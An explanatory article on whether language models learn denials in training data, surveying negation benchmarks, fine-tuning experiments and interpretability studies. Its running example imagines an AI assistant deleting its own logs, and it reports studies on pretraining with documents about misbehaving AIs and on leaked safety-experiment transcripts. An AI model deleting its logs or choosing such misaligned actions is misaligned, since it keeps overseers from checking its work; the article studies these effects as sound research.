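# Whether language models absorb negated statements from their training data

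## What would it mean for a model to absorb a denial?

A large language model learns to write by predicting what comes next in a very large body of text. Some of that text consists of denials. Encyclopedia writers deny that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, companies deny wrongdoing, and researchers who test AI systems report that a system did not cheat. After training on many sentences of the form "A does not do Y", a model may learn that A does not do Y. Or it may learn only an *association* that makes it more likely to produce Y after A, regardless of what the writers asserted about the two. In the second case, the model has learned something close to the opposite of what the writers meant.

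### Learning from a text and reading one

A model handles text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. During training, software compares those probabilities with the token that came next in the text, and adjusts the model's *weights*, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to make that token slightly more probable. The first and by far the longest stage of training is called *pretraining*. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) pretrained fairly small models of 6.9 billion weights on 500 billion tokens of web text.

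OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* notes that the model sees only examples of fluent language in training, with no labels marking statements as true or false. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) observe in their paper of the same name that the text inevitably contains errors and half-truths. A sentence with "not" in it goes through the same calculation as a sentence without one, and that calculation may favour the link between the sentence's terms over the denial.

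After pretraining, developers refine the model, in large part through *fine-tuning*, which is further training on a smaller set of texts. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned their models on 2.15 million conversations, about 4 billion tokens, which is less than a hundredth of the amount used in pretraining. Researchers also use fine-tuning in experiments. To test how a model responds to a particular claim, they have another model write many documents that all convey it, then train on those documents. This method is called *synthetic document fine-tuning*.

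Unlike training text, the text a user types into a prompt does not change the model's weights. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes learning from the prompt as activating what the model already learned in pretraining, without updating its parameters. Researchers call text in the prompt *in context*, and they speak of *out-of-context learning* when a model uses information from training documents that the prompt does not contain.

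A model can handle the same facts quite differently depending on whether it reads them in a prompt or is fine-tuned on them. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) used one-sentence descriptions of fictional celebrities, such as a "Daphne Barrington" who directed an invented film. They either fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on the sentences or put the whole set in its prompt. Then they gave the model a description and checked which of four names it preferred. With the sentences in the prompt, it was almost always right. After fine-tuning, it scored near zero on people whose names had always come before their descriptions in training, because it preferred other names that it had seen at the ends of training sentences. Fine-tuning did better when the facts belonged to a larger, coherent body of knowledge.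 Still, a model that understands "not" perfectly well in a prompt could learn something other than the denial when trained on the same sentence.

### What the word "not" covers

Linguists call a word, phrase or affix that marks a denial a *negation cue*. *Negation-Instance Based Evaluation of End-to-End Negation Resolution* (2021) gives the examples "not", "no more" and the "im-" in "imprecise". "Not" is the most common cue, with 57% of occurrences by the count in *Probing structural constraints of negation in Pretrained Language Models* (2024). Some verbs deny by their meaning alone. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers* (Petcu, Bhargav and colleagues, 2025) lists "refuse", "avoid", "lack" and "fail" among them.

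The *scope* of a cue is the part of the text that the cue negates. Aria, an invented AI assistant, keeps logs of its own actions. In "Aria does not delete its logs", the scope is the whole claim. The scope is often harder to identify. "Aria does not delete its logs to save space" can mean that Aria keeps its logs, or that it deletes them for some other reason.

A negation cue does not negate everything in its sentence. In a handout for a Stanford linguistics course, Potts compares "Sam stopped smoking" with "Sam didn't stop smoking". Both presuppose that Sam used to smoke. By the same reasoning, "Aria has not stopped deleting its logs" means that Aria still deletes them, despite the "not".

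People also tend to deny things for a reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Negation* (2015) describes the typical denial as a response to a proposition that someone in the conversation has put forward or at least considered. "My wife is not pregnant" is an odd remark if the possibility has never come up. So someone who reads that Aria does not delete its logs may reasonably suspect that someone worried it did. A model that associates Aria with log deletion more strongly after training has therefore learned something real about the text. It makes an error if it then answers that Aria deletes its logs.

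### Denials, prohibitions, disclaimers and condemnations

Writers can deny or oppose an act in several ways, and these commit them to different things. An *in-sentence denial* puts the negating word inside the claim, as in "Aria does not delete its logs." The author is stating a fact, and a model trained on the sentence can be right or wrong about it.

A *prohibition*, such as "Aria should not delete its logs", states a rule but leaves open whether Aria follows it. People seldom forbid what nobody would do, so a reader could take the rule as a sign that Aria might delete its logs. A reader who knows that developers train their systems to follow such rules could just as well take it as a sign that Aria does not. Both inferences are reasonable, but what a model should retain from the sentence is the rule.

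Developers experiment with both descriptive and normative wording. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) used synthetic document fine-tuning to teach the AI company Anthropic's models about the intended character of its assistant, Claude. Some documents described what "Anthropic wants" Claude to be like, while others described the same sort of trait as something Claude tends to show. The team also turned each set of documents into question-and-answer chats. Models trained on the documents did better on tests of factual recall than models trained on the chats, whatever the framing.

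A *disclaimer* puts the denial in a separate sentence from the claim, as in "The following report is false. Aria deleted its logs on Tuesday night, and by morning the engineers had noticed." Every sentence after the first is affirmative. By the tenth sentence of a longer report, there may be no nearby cue that the text is false, and if the first line is lost before the text reaches the training data, the denial is lost too.

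*Condemnation* belongs in a separate class. In "Aria deleted its logs, and that was wrong," the writer disapproves of the deed and also asserts that it happened. If a model trains on thousands of such sentences and then answers that Aria deleted its logs, it has made no error, and it would be a mistake to score the answer as a failure to understand negation. Developers might still dislike the result, since a model could learn from many condemnations that AI systems do this kind of thing, but they would then be objecting to the choice of training text.

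### Three possible results, and how to tell them apart

Suppose we fine-tune a model that has never seen the name Aria on a few thousand documents whose authors all state that Aria does not delete its logs. The model may store the denial. It may store only an association between Aria and log deletion, without the "not". Or it may store nothing that it can use.

A common measure is the *belief rate*, the share of a model's answers that treat a claim as true. Here the claim is "Aria deletes its logs". In a made-up example, 20 of 100 answers treat the claim as true before training. If 2 do afterwards, the model has probably stored the denial. If 70 do, it has stored the association. If the number is still 20, training has had no visible effect.

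One yes-or-no question is a poor instrument, though. A model that has stored nothing may answer "no" simply because an assistant that destroys its own records sounds unlikely, and it would then look just like a model that had learned the denial. Several questions together do better:

| Question | Model that stored the denial | Model that stored only the association | Model that stored nothing usable |
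|---|---|---|---|
| Does Aria delete its logs? | No | Yes, more often than before training | Same as before training |
| Is it true that Aria deletes its logs? Is it true that Aria keeps them? | "No" to deleting, "yes" to keeping | "Yes" to deleting, sometimes "yes" to keeping as well | Same as for any unfamiliar name |
| An auditor asks for Aria's records from March. What does she find? | The records | A gap where the records should be | A generic guess |
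| What is Aria known for? | Leaving its logs alone | Something to do with deleting logs | Nothing in particular, or an invention |

The experimenter should put the same questions to the model before training, and also ask about a name that appears in none of the documents, say Boreas. A model that agrees both that Boreas deletes its logs and that Boreas keeps them is agreeing regardless of what the statement says. Questions that give the description and ask for the name, such as "Which assistant never deletes its logs?", also need caution. The fine-tuned model that Lampinen and colleagues tested could not reverse plain affirmative statements, so a failure to answer "Aria" may have nothing to do with negation.

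A null result needs a further control, because a model can fail to use a training text for reasons unrelated to negation. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the largest GPT-3 model on descriptions of seven fictitious chatbots, including one called Pangolin that answers in German. They then asked the model to reply as each chatbot would, without restating the description. When the training set repeated the same wording, accuracy was about 0%, no better than the 2% the model scored without fine-tuning. When they paraphrased each description in some 300 ways, the model could act on what it had read, and rewording even a tenth of the training examples was enough to beat the 2% baseline. All of these descriptions were affirmative statements.

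The Aria experiment therefore needs a second copy of the model, trained in the same way on documents whose authors state that Aria *does* delete its logs. If that copy learns what it was taught and the copy trained on denials does not, negation is the likely cause. If neither learns, the training was too weak to test the effect of negation.

A real model may not fit into one column of the table. It might correctly answer "no" to the direct question but, when asked for a short story about Aria, write one in which the assistant wipes its logs. The answers to these questions also don't show what the model itself would do with a log file and a delete command. That is a matter of *behavioural propensity*, which is how often a model does something when it has the chance.

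### Text about AI as training data for AI

The Aria example represents a large body of real text. New models train on what people have written about earlier ones, including fiction, news, safety research, company rules and test reports. Much of this text is about things that an AI should not do, might do or did not do. Alex Turner's essay *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI* states the strong form of the worry: pretraining a capable model on posts by people who expect capable models to turn out badly makes it more likely to adopt the bad goals it has read about.

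In a controlled test, Tice and colleagues pretrained several versions of the same model and gave each one thousands of invented dilemmas, in which an AI assistant had to choose between an *aligned* action, one in keeping with what its developers intend, and a tempting misaligned one. The version trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Using a blocklist to remove most discussion of AI from the training data lowered the rate to 31%. Adding machine-written documents about misbehaving AIs, about 1% of the training tokens, raised it from 45% to 51%, but the increase disappeared on questions for which the team had written no documents. Adding documents about AIs that behave well lowered the rate to 9%, and this improvement also appeared on questions the documents didn't cover.

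These results are strong evidence that models learn behavior from descriptions of AI, but much weaker evidence about denials. The added documents portray an AI choosing one option, which is an affirmative statement. The blocklist removes all talk of AI, so we can't tell whether the warnings, the condemnations or the denials caused the harm. The documents about well-behaved AIs do offer a hint about denials, because they also explained why the AI had avoided the other option. The text that worked best therefore included the bad deed, a denial of it and a description of what the AI did instead.

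Text can reach a model without the words that frame it. Anthropic reported in the Claude 4 system card that roughly 150,000 transcripts from one of its safety experiments had ended up in Claude Opus 4's pretraining data without the prompts that explained the experiment's fictional setting. Early versions of the model sometimes brought up details of the fiction as though they were real, including "Jones Foods", a chicken company supposedly involved in the model's training. Extra training removed most of the habit, and Anthropic concluded from small experiments that a broader effect on behaviour was very unlikely. Because the framing text was missing, nobody can tell from this episode whether a disclaimer on each transcript would have prevented the problem. Anthropic now puts machine-readable markers in the transcripts it publishes so that developers can leave them out of pretraining, which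 works whether or not a disclaimer would affect what a model learns.

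## Can models tell a negated question from a plain one?

The experiment with Aria, the invented assistant, depends on the model understanding the experimenter's questions. If the model overlooks a "not", its answer is weak evidence of what it learned in training. Since 2019, researchers have tested whether models notice negation, mostly by giving a model a plain question or sentence, then the same one with a negation added, and checking whether the answer changes as it should. Models have improved a good deal since then, but in tests from 2026 commercial models often gave the same answer to both versions. Some of these apparent failures come from flaws in the tests.

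### Robins, birds and BERT

Many of the early tests used Google's BERT, which fills in a blank in a sentence by giving each candidate word a probability, rather than writing text from left to right. Ettinger (2019), in *What BERT is not*, took sentences from a 1983 experiment on human readers, such as "A robin is a ___" and "A robin is not a ___", each with the possible endings "bird" and "tree". Because so many words could truthfully complete a negated sentence, Ettinger checked only which of the two endings BERT gave a higher probability. Over 72 sentences, this was the true ending for every plain sentence and the false ending for every negated one, so BERT rated "A robin is not a bird" above "A robin is not a tree".

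Human readers briefly do something similar. The 1983 study recorded the N400, an electrical brain response that appears about 400 milliseconds after a word and reflects how well the word fits what came before. "Bird" fitted better than "tree" after both "A robin is" and "A robin is not", though people with time to think know that "A robin is not a bird" is false. Ettinger chose these sentences because they separate quick association from considered judgement, and BERT's answers matched the quick association.

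One objection to these sentences is that nobody has a reason to say that a robin is not a tree. Ettinger added 16 items from a later study in which half the sentences were ones people might say, such as "Most smokers find that quitting isn't very easy". The larger version of BERT preferred the true ending for every natural negated sentence and for none of the unnatural ones, such as a sentence about vitamins and proteins not being very bad. Sixteen items are very few, but the contrast is stark. Ettinger suspects that the natural sentences are more common in the training data, in which case BERT may have learned how people talk about quitting smoking without learning how "not" changes a sentence's meaning.

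Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, ran a much larger test. They inserted a "not" into each sentence of an existing collection of fill-in-the-blank facts, which gave them 42,867 negated sentences. Then they compared the words that each of five models proposed for the plain and negated versions. They measured how often the top word was the same and how closely the full rankings of candidate words correlated, with 100% meaning identical rankings. The right answers to "Birds can ___" and "Birds cannot ___" shouldn't overlap, so high numbers are bad. The rank correlation was above 85% in most cases. In the largest group of facts, the top word stayed the same 45% to 89% of the time, depending on the model.

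BERT offered "fly" for both sentences about birds, and it completed "A beagle is not a type of" with "dog". It did better on "Lexus is not owned by", where it changed its answer from Toyota to Ferrari. After "The capital of X is not", it proposed words like "listed" and "known", which people do use to continue such a sentence. The models also had to fill every blank, even when they lacked the relevant knowledge.

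A second finding by Kassner and Schütze suggests a possible explanation. When they put a stray word in front of a plain sentence, as in "Talk? Birds can ___", BERT answered "talk". Mentioning a word was enough to draw the answer towards it, whatever the sentence meant.

### Larger models and longer passages

Making models larger than BERT did not fix the problem. *Language models are not naysayers* (Truong, Baldwin and colleagues, 2023) tested models that write from left to right, with between 125 million and 175 billion weights. It gave each model an opening such as "Ibuprofen isn't a kind of" and measured what share of the most likely continuations, weighted by probability, came from a list of wrong words like "painkiller" and "drug". This error score rose as the models grew. It was 0.08 for a model with 6 billion weights and 0.17 for OpenAI's GPT-3, which has 175 billion.

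Weak models score somewhat better on this measure than they should. A small model that continues the sentence with something irrelevant also avoids the listed wrong words, so it gets a good score without understanding anything. Another result from the same study is less open to this objection. When Truong and colleagues put the plain statement before the negated one ("An expectorant is a type of medicine. An expectorant isn't a type of"), the error score rose sharply, because the models tended to repeat the earlier statement.

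InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, did slightly worse still on the blanks. But it was much better at judging whether one sentence follows from another when the answer depends on a negation. Accuracy rose from 27% to 64% on one set of such problems and from 53% to 77% on another. It did not improve on a set that requires reasoning from the specific to the general. For example, if a man does not own a dog, it doesn't follow that he owns no mammal, since he may have a cat. InstructGPT scored 47% on these problems, where guessing would give 50%. Truong and colleagues also tried a few of the harder items on ChatGPT, which did well on them, and cautioned that their main findings might not hold for newer models.

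Answering questions about what follows from a denial in a passage is closer to what people want from a model than filling in a blank. *CONDAQA* (Ravichander, Gardner and Marasović, 2022) contains 14,182 such questions, based on Wikipedia passages. According to one passage, the family of Isaac Disraeli, the prime minister's father, was "of no great distinction", and his son invented a grander origin. The question is whether the son would have been flattered by a biography that explored his middle-class upbringing. To answer it, a reader has to understand the denial and reason from it.

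Ravichander and colleagues also had crowdworkers rewrite each passage in three ways: rephrasing the denial, changing what it applied to, and removing it. A model counts as *consistent* on a question only if it answers correctly for the original passage and all three rewrites. This is a much harder standard than accuracy. A program that always gives the most common answer gets 48% of questions right but is consistent on only 1%. The best model they tested reached 73% accuracy and 42% consistency, while people reached 92% and 82%.

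The model did worst when an edit changed the right answer. Among questions it had answered correctly for the original passage, it was still right 91% of the time when the workers moved the scope of the negation without changing the right answer, but 63% of the time when the move did change it. In 1,080 cases where removing the negation should have reversed the answer, the model changed its answer 44% of the time. Ravichander and colleagues took this as a sign of some progress over the 2019 results, since the model did at least react to the negation.

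### What is not the capital of Spain?

The most thorough recent test of the basic skill is *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (Yoon, Lim and colleagues, 2026), from Seoul National University. The researchers added "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" to questions from six existing benchmarks, producing 105,048 pairs of a plain question and its negation. Two of the benchmarks test factual knowledge, two require reasoning about invented worlds, and two ask about pictures. The researchers gave the model the two questions in each pair separately. When it answered the plain question correctly, they checked whether it gave the same answer to the negated one, and counted how often this happened. For example, a model that correctly names Madrid as the capital of Spain fails if it also names Madrid when asked what is *not* the capital of Spain.

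| Model | Plain questions answered correctly | Same answer repeated under negation |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39% | 71% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 33% | 61% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 42% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 45% | 37% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54% | 40% |

Larger models did better within Google's Gemma family, the reverse of the trend that Truong and colleagues saw in 2023. But GPT-5.6 Luna, a commercial model from OpenAI, repeated its answer about as often as the middle-sized Gemma. When the models did change their answers, between 87% and 98% of the new answers were of the right type, such as another city when the question asked about a capital.

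The type of question also matters. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated its answer 34% of the time on simple facts and 65% of the time on one of the two sets about invented worlds. A typical question in that set asks who did not influence a fictional person's field of work, so the model has to identify the field before it can exclude anyone.

The conclusion should be tempered because the questions are strange. Few people ever ask what is not the capital of Spain, and almost anything is a correct answer. Someone who read the question in an email might well assume the "not" was a typo and reply "Madrid". Some of the repeated answers may come from models interpreting the question the same way. The grading seems sound. GPT-5.6 Luna judged all the answers, including its own, but its verdicts on repetition matched those of human graders in 98% of the cases compared.

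Yoon and colleagues also found that a model was more likely to repeat its original answer to a negated question when it had been more confident of that answer, although someone who is certain that Madrid is the capital should find it easy to rule Madrid out. The models also had favourite answers to negated questions, and they did worst when the favourite was the answer they should have dropped. In one comparison, Gemma 3 12B changed its answer 53% of the time when its favourite was something else, but only 34% of the time when its favourite was the original answer. Both patterns would make sense if the model answers a negated question by suppressing the original answer, but not enough when that answer is strong, instead of using what it knows to decide what to exclude. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, likewise found that models which answer negated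 questions wrongly still contain parts that process the negation correctly.

### Agreeing and disagreeing with "should not"

Negation matters more when the question is about what someone ought to do. Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Syntactic Framing Fragility*, audited 23 models on 14 ethical dilemmas. In one, a repairman cannot afford surgery that may prevent his daughter's permanent disability, and he has just done a job for a store that would be easy to break into. Each model read a proposal that he should rob the store, or that he should not, and had to agree or disagree. It answered each version 30 times. Elkins and Chun counted a model as endorsing the robbery if it agreed that he should or disagreed that he should not.

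Averaged over all the dilemmas, eight small open models endorsed the action at a rate of 0.29 when the proposal said "should" and 0.80 when it said "should not". With the same change in wording, the rate rose from 0.25 to 0.40 for eight American commercial models and fell slightly, from 0.31 to 0.27, for seven Chinese ones.

The raw answers suggest that the small models mostly disagreed with the proposal, whether it said the family should or should not commit the robbery. An endorsement rate of 0.29 under "should" means that they disagreed 71% of the time, and a rate of 0.80 under "should not" means that they disagreed 80% of the time. The higher rate therefore doesn't show that they recommend robbery when told not to. A model that ignores "not" would behave like this, and so would a model that tends to disagree with whatever it reads. Elkins and Chun favour the first explanation, but these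 averages fit both. Rejecting both proposals is also not always a contradiction. Someone who thinks the robbery would be excusable but not a duty can disagree both that the family should do it and that they should not.

Whatever the cause, a user of such a model would get contradictory advice depending on how they phrased the question. Commercial models varied widely. Elkins and Chun measured the largest difference in endorsement across four wordings of each proposal, on a scale from 0 to 1. The gap was 0.00 for Gemini 3 Flash and 0.71 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Letting a model reason first narrowed the gap for some. It fell from 0.48 to 0.23 in the reasoning version of xAI's Grok 4.1, while other model families improved less.

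### "Incorrect", "not correct" and "avoid"

The form of the negation changes the result too. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) asked 29 models yes-or-no questions about what follows from sentences with words like "probably" and "must" in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*. For example, given that Savir must be at the party, the model has to decide whether Savir will probably be there. Some negated questions used a prefix ("Is it incorrect that...?" or "Is it invalid to conclude that...?") and others used a separate word ("Is it not correct that...?" or "Is it not valid to conclude that...?"). The answers should be identical by strict logic, but accuracy was 52.3% with the prefix and 33.6% with "not".

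The gap was large for the strongest models. Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 78% to 21% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 79% to 18%. The low scores for "not correct" probably reflect an ambiguity in the question, which Hasan and colleagues acknowledge, more than an inability to handle "not". In ordinary English, "Is it not correct that Savir will be there?" invites agreement, and a person who answers "yes" means that he will be. Opus 4.7 answered "yes" to 10% of the questions with a prefix and 66% of those with "not", which is about what a fluent speaker might do. Several of the weakest models hardly reacted to the change in wording.

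A fairer comparison is between "Is it true that...?" and "Is it false that...?", since neither has a hidden second meaning. Accuracy was 71% for the first and 58% for the second, so negation did reduce accuracy, but only moderately. Hasan and colleagues switched off step-by-step reasoning wherever a model allowed it, so these figures are for answers given with little or no such reasoning.

The benchmark also showed that many models lean towards "yes" or "no" regardless of the question, a fault that has little to do with negation. The smallest model in Alibaba's Qwen 3 family said "yes" to nearly everything and still had an overall accuracy of 55%. To detect this bias, the researchers measured each model's accuracy separately on questions where "yes" was right and questions where "no" was right, and used the lower figure as its score. Random guessing would score 0.5, and only 9 of the 29 models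 did better. On the plain questions alone, only 10 did.

Models are similarly sensitive to negation in instructions. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, asked models for answers of an exact length and varied only the phrasing of the request. Across eleven models, answers had the right length 49.5% of the time with "Answer using exactly N words", 39.0% with "Do not use more or fewer than N words", and 28.9% with "Avoid using any number of words other than N".

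Other results weaken the case against negative instructions. "Do not fail to answer using exactly N words", which has two negatives, did as well as the plain version, at 50.1%. The researchers also tried two other affirmative wordings on nine of the models, where the original plain instruction scored 54.9%. A longer wording scored 48.2%, and one that put the number at the end of the sentence scored 36.7%, hardly better than the 33.8% for "avoid". Sentence length and the position of the number therefore account for much of the difference that might be blamed on negation. It is reasonable to conclude that a short, direct instruction with the number near the verb works best, but the experiment gives much weaker support to the common advice never to tell a model what not to do.

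### Misreading a question and mislearning a sentence

All of these tests measure how models handle negation in the prompt. A model that answers "Madrid" when asked what is not the capital of Spain has learned the right fact but used it wrongly. If a model trains on "Aria does not delete its logs" and learns the wrong fact, the error appears later, when somebody asks a plain question about Aria.

Kassner and Schütze showed in a small experiment how a model can have one of these two abilities without the other. They trained a BERT model from scratch on artificial sentences about 200 subjects, using 20 adjectives in pairs of opposites such as "good" and "bad". Half the sentences were negated. If a subject was good, the true sentences were "x is good" and "x is not bad". For 70% of the subjects, the model trained on both kinds of sentence. For the rest, it trained on only one kind, and they tested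 it on the other.

BERT completed the sentences it had trained on, including negated ones, with an accuracy of 0.9, so it had learned which adjective went with "not" in each. On sentences it had not seen, accuracy was 0.2. After training on "x is not bad", it mostly failed to produce "x is good", and it did no better in the opposite direction. When the researchers then fine-tuned it to label sentences as true or false, it labelled unseen ones perfectly. It could learn what "not" does to a sentence, but predicting missing words had not taught it. BERT was a small model of an old type, and it failed in both directions, so the trouble was partly a general difficulty in drawing conclusions from training text. Even so, the experiment shows that a model can memorise a negated statement word for word and still be unable to use it.

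A model that can't distinguish a negated sentence from a plain one will probably not learn much from the negation. During training, a model processes a sentence the same way it processes a prompt, and its weights are adjusted according to how well it predicted each word. If its internal state after "Aria does not" is nearly the same as after "Aria does", training on either sentence will make "delete" more likely in nearly the same way. The 2019 BERT model, which always preferred "bird" as the next word after "A robin is not a", was therefore poorly suited to learning from negated statements.

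A model may read denials perfectly and still fail to learn from them. Similarly, the Gemini model that Lampinen and colleagues tested could use plain facts in its prompt but not always after fine-tuning. So a high score on Ravichander and colleagues' Wikipedia questions is no evidence that a model would learn the right thing from fine-tuning on the same passages. Likewise, the repetition rates of 37% to 71% do not estimate how many denials a model would learn wrongly in training.

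A model's failure to learn a denial in training is also weak evidence that it can't read one. Suppose a model trained on documents denying that Aria deletes its logs answers that Aria does delete them. The experimenter can paste one of those documents into the prompt and ask again. If the answer becomes correct, the model can read the denial, and the error comes from what it stored in training. If the answer stays wrong, the model may be misreading the denial, or it may hold the false belief too firmly for a sentence in the prompt to change it. The second explanation is plausible because models have been found to repeat confident answers more often. Testing a control model that never trained on the documents can help separate the two explanations.

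Negated questions are a particularly poor test of what a model learned from denials, because a model can answer them correctly without having understood the denials. Suppose a model is trained on statements that Aria does not delete its logs, but stores only a link between Aria and deleting logs. Given the prompt "Aria does not", it may well write "delete its logs", which is correct. A plain question about what Aria does at the end of a working day can expose the mistake, because the model might give the same answer, which would be wrong.

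## What happens inside a model when it reads "not"?

When a model is asked what is not the capital of Spain and answers "Madrid", the "not" has usually still affected its computation. Researchers can check this because they can read and change every number the model computes on the way to its answer. Two groups did so in 2026, and both found that "not" alters the computation even when the answer stays the same.

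The models in these studies store a list of a few thousand numbers for each token, called its internal state, and update it through a stack of layers. *Attention heads* copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. In "What is the capital of Spain?", a head can bring information from "Spain" to the end of the question. *Neurons* operate on each token's state separately and can make particular words more or less likely. The model computes the first word of its answer from the state of the last token in the prompt, so "not" can affect that word only if information about it reaches the last token.

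### From "not" to "Paris"

Yoon and colleagues traced this route mainly in Gemma 3 12B, which has 48 layers, using questions where the model had correctly switched to a new answer. They first used *activation patching*, which means running a model on two nearly identical prompts and copying some of its internal numbers from the first run into the second. If the second run's answer then moves towards the first run's answer, the copied numbers carried part of the difference between the prompts.

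Information about "not" reaches the last token indirectly. In layers 8 to 11, attention heads move it to the words that indicate what type of answer the question needs, here "the capital of". In layers 22 to 25, heads move it from there, and from other words in the question, to the last token. Each of these steps accounted for 15% to 22% of the change in preference between the old answer and the new one, compared with about 1% for the direct path from "not" to the last token.

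Adding "not" shifts the model's internal state at the last token in much the same direction whatever the question is about. *Cosine similarity* measures how closely two shifts align, with 1 meaning exactly the same direction and 0 meaning unrelated directions. At layer 22, the shifts for individual questions had an average cosine similarity of 0.853 to the mean shift. Because questions about capitals, colours and sports all share this direction, it works more like a general flag that the prompt contains a negation than like a specific answer such as "Paris".

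To test whether the model uses this flag, the researchers subtracted the mean shift from the state of the last token. The model returned to its original answer in up to 48.6% of cases, compared with 4.6% when they subtracted nothing. The flag therefore affects the answer, but in about half the cases the model kept its new answer without it. The effect was much weaker outside the Gemma family. In a follow-up on factual questions, removing the flag brought back the original answer 57% of the time in Gemma 3 12B, 21% in Llama 3.1 8B and 11% in Qwen3.5 9B.

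In Gemma's later layers, some heads then take less information from "Spain". One head in layer 31 gave words like "Spain" 36% of its attention on plain questions and 9% on negated ones, which weakened the support for "Madrid". Other heads take more information from "the capital of". These heads support the whole category, and removing their output made every answer of the right type less likely. Finally, some neurons push the model towards one member of the category, such as "Paris".

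A small share of the neurons accounts for much of their effect. Yoon and colleagues gave each neuron an attribution score, which estimates how much its change under negation favours the new answer over the old one. The top 1% of neurons (3,533) accounted for 39.7% of the total positive score. Resetting 256 neurons to their values for the plain question undid 25% of the change in preference, while resetting randomly chosen neurons undid almost none.

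Those neurons mostly lower the old answer's probability. When the researchers doubled the neurons' response to "not", the old answer's probability typically fell by a factor of nearly 4,000. The new answer's probability also fell, but only by a factor of about three, which is why it becomes the more likely of the two.

The neurons also tend to promote the same few candidates within a category, whichever answer the question rules out. This would explain why models do worst when the candidate they rank highest is the answer to avoid. For example, a model that ranks Paris highest among cities is likely to answer wrongly when asked which city is not the capital of France.

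### Why "Madrid" sometimes survives

When the model repeats its original answer, the same parts respond to "not", but more weakly. The head in layer 31 cut its attention to words like "Spain" from 38% to 17%, compared with 9% in successful cases. Yoon and colleagues then strengthened the response on 606 questions where Gemma had repeated its answer. Removing what five such heads contributed from those words lowered the repetition rate from 100% to 95%, and doubling the response of the 256 neurons lowered it to 59%. So a stronger response would have fixed about two in five of these failures, and something else must explain the rest.

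Before choosing a word, a model gives each candidate a raw score, called a *logit*. Suppose that "not" cuts Madrid's lead over Paris by 8 points. If Madrid led by 5 points without "not", Paris now wins. If Madrid led by 10, Madrid still wins, and the model repeats its original answer because its confidence in the fact was so high.

This explanation fits the finding that models repeat confident answers more often, but the team's direct test did not support it. In all four models they tested, the heads that read "Spain" gave no more support to the original answer in failures than in successes, and in the smallest model they gave less. If strong support defeats the suppression, most of that support must come from other parts of the model.

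Yoon and colleagues used the diagnosis to design a training method, *Adaptive Logit Inversion Training*, that demands a larger correction where the model was more confident. For each pair of questions, they took the model's scores on the plain version and on the negated one, and extended the change between them:

target scores = plain scores + β × (negated scores − plain scores)

The change in scores caused by negation is multiplied by β, the smallest value, starting from 1, at which some other answer beats the original by as much as the original led on the plain question. For example, suppose Madrid leads Paris by 4 points on the plain question and by 1 on the negated one, a change of 3 points. For Paris to lead by 4, the change has to be 8 points, so β is about 2.7. The model is then trained to reproduce the resulting scores, with a penalty for changing its answers to plain questions.

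After training on almost 15,000 pairs of factual questions, Gemma 3 12B changed its answer on 97% of new questions from the same source, up from 58%. On five other benchmarks the rate rose from 47% to 85%. Its average score on four general tests barely moved, from 78.0% to 77.7%.

Simpler methods also raised the rate, but they had drawbacks. Fine-tuning on sample alternatives made the model give the same reply almost every time. On the original benchmark, the most frequent answer in each category made up about 92% of the model's answers. With two methods that penalise the original answer, only about half of the new answers were of the right type.

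The new method helped little when the answer to avoid was also the model's most likely answer, raising the rate of changed answers only from 34% to 40%. This makes sense, since the method amplifies the existing suppression and does not teach the model to work out which answer the question excludes.

### Responding to "not" without changing the answer

Zhou and colleagues measured accuracy and sensitivity to negation separately, whereas most benchmarks combine them. They gave six models of about 7 billion weights pairs of prompts such as "An animal that is indeed an amphibian is a" and "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", and compared the scores for "frog" and "dog". *Accuracy* is the share of prompts on which the right word scores higher. *Sensitivity* is the share of pairs in which "not" raises the score of "dog" relative to "frog", even if "frog" still scores higher.

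The models were 92% to 97% accurate on the affirmative prompts and 45% to 58% accurate on the negated ones, but their sensitivity was 95% to 98%. Sensitivity is an easy test to pass, since a model that rates "frog" twenty times likelier than "dog" without the "not" and three times likelier with it passes but still gives the wrong answer. The high sensitivity does show that these models don't ignore "not".

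Zhou and colleagues attribute the wrong answers to a competing process. Some attention heads in the middle and later layers seem to favour words that commonly occur alongside "amphibian", regardless of the negation. When the team stopped all heads above a certain layer from copying information, accuracy on negated prompts rose from 50% to 68% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 45% to 66% in Mistral 7B, leaving about a third of the answers wrong. These gains are somewhat inflated, because the team reported results for whichever cut-off layer worked best for each model on the same prompts.

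The shortcut seems to form early in pretraining. OLMo 2, an open model, has released copies saved at different points in training. Accuracy on negated prompts first fell sharply across these copies, then partly recovered and levelled off. The model was already sensitive to negation early on, so it apparently learned to respond to "not" while learning associations strong enough to override that response.

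The two groups differ on how a model processes "not" when it handles negation correctly. Yoon and colleagues emphasise suppression of the original idea, while Zhou and colleagues found more evidence that the model builds a representation of the opposite idea. In the middle layers, a prompt about things that are not gases made "solid" more likely, and one about places not in Asia made "America" more likely. With another model as judge, words related to the negated phrase were among the most promoted in over 80% of examples, while words related to the original phrase were among the most suppressed in just over 30%. This comparison is probably biased towards finding construction, since many more words fit "not in Asia" than "Asia".

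The difference may also come from the prompts. "An animal that is not an amphibian" describes a group with familiar members, such as mammals, which gives the model something to construct, while "not the capital of Spain" describes nearly everything in the world. The studies agree well on the route negation takes through the model. Zhou and colleagues could detect "not" at the position of the phrase it negates by about layer 4 of Llama 3.1 8B, and the heads that mattered most for the answer were around layer 14. In a version of that model fine-tuned to follow instructions, Yoon and colleagues found that removing their negation flag had the most effect at layer 13.

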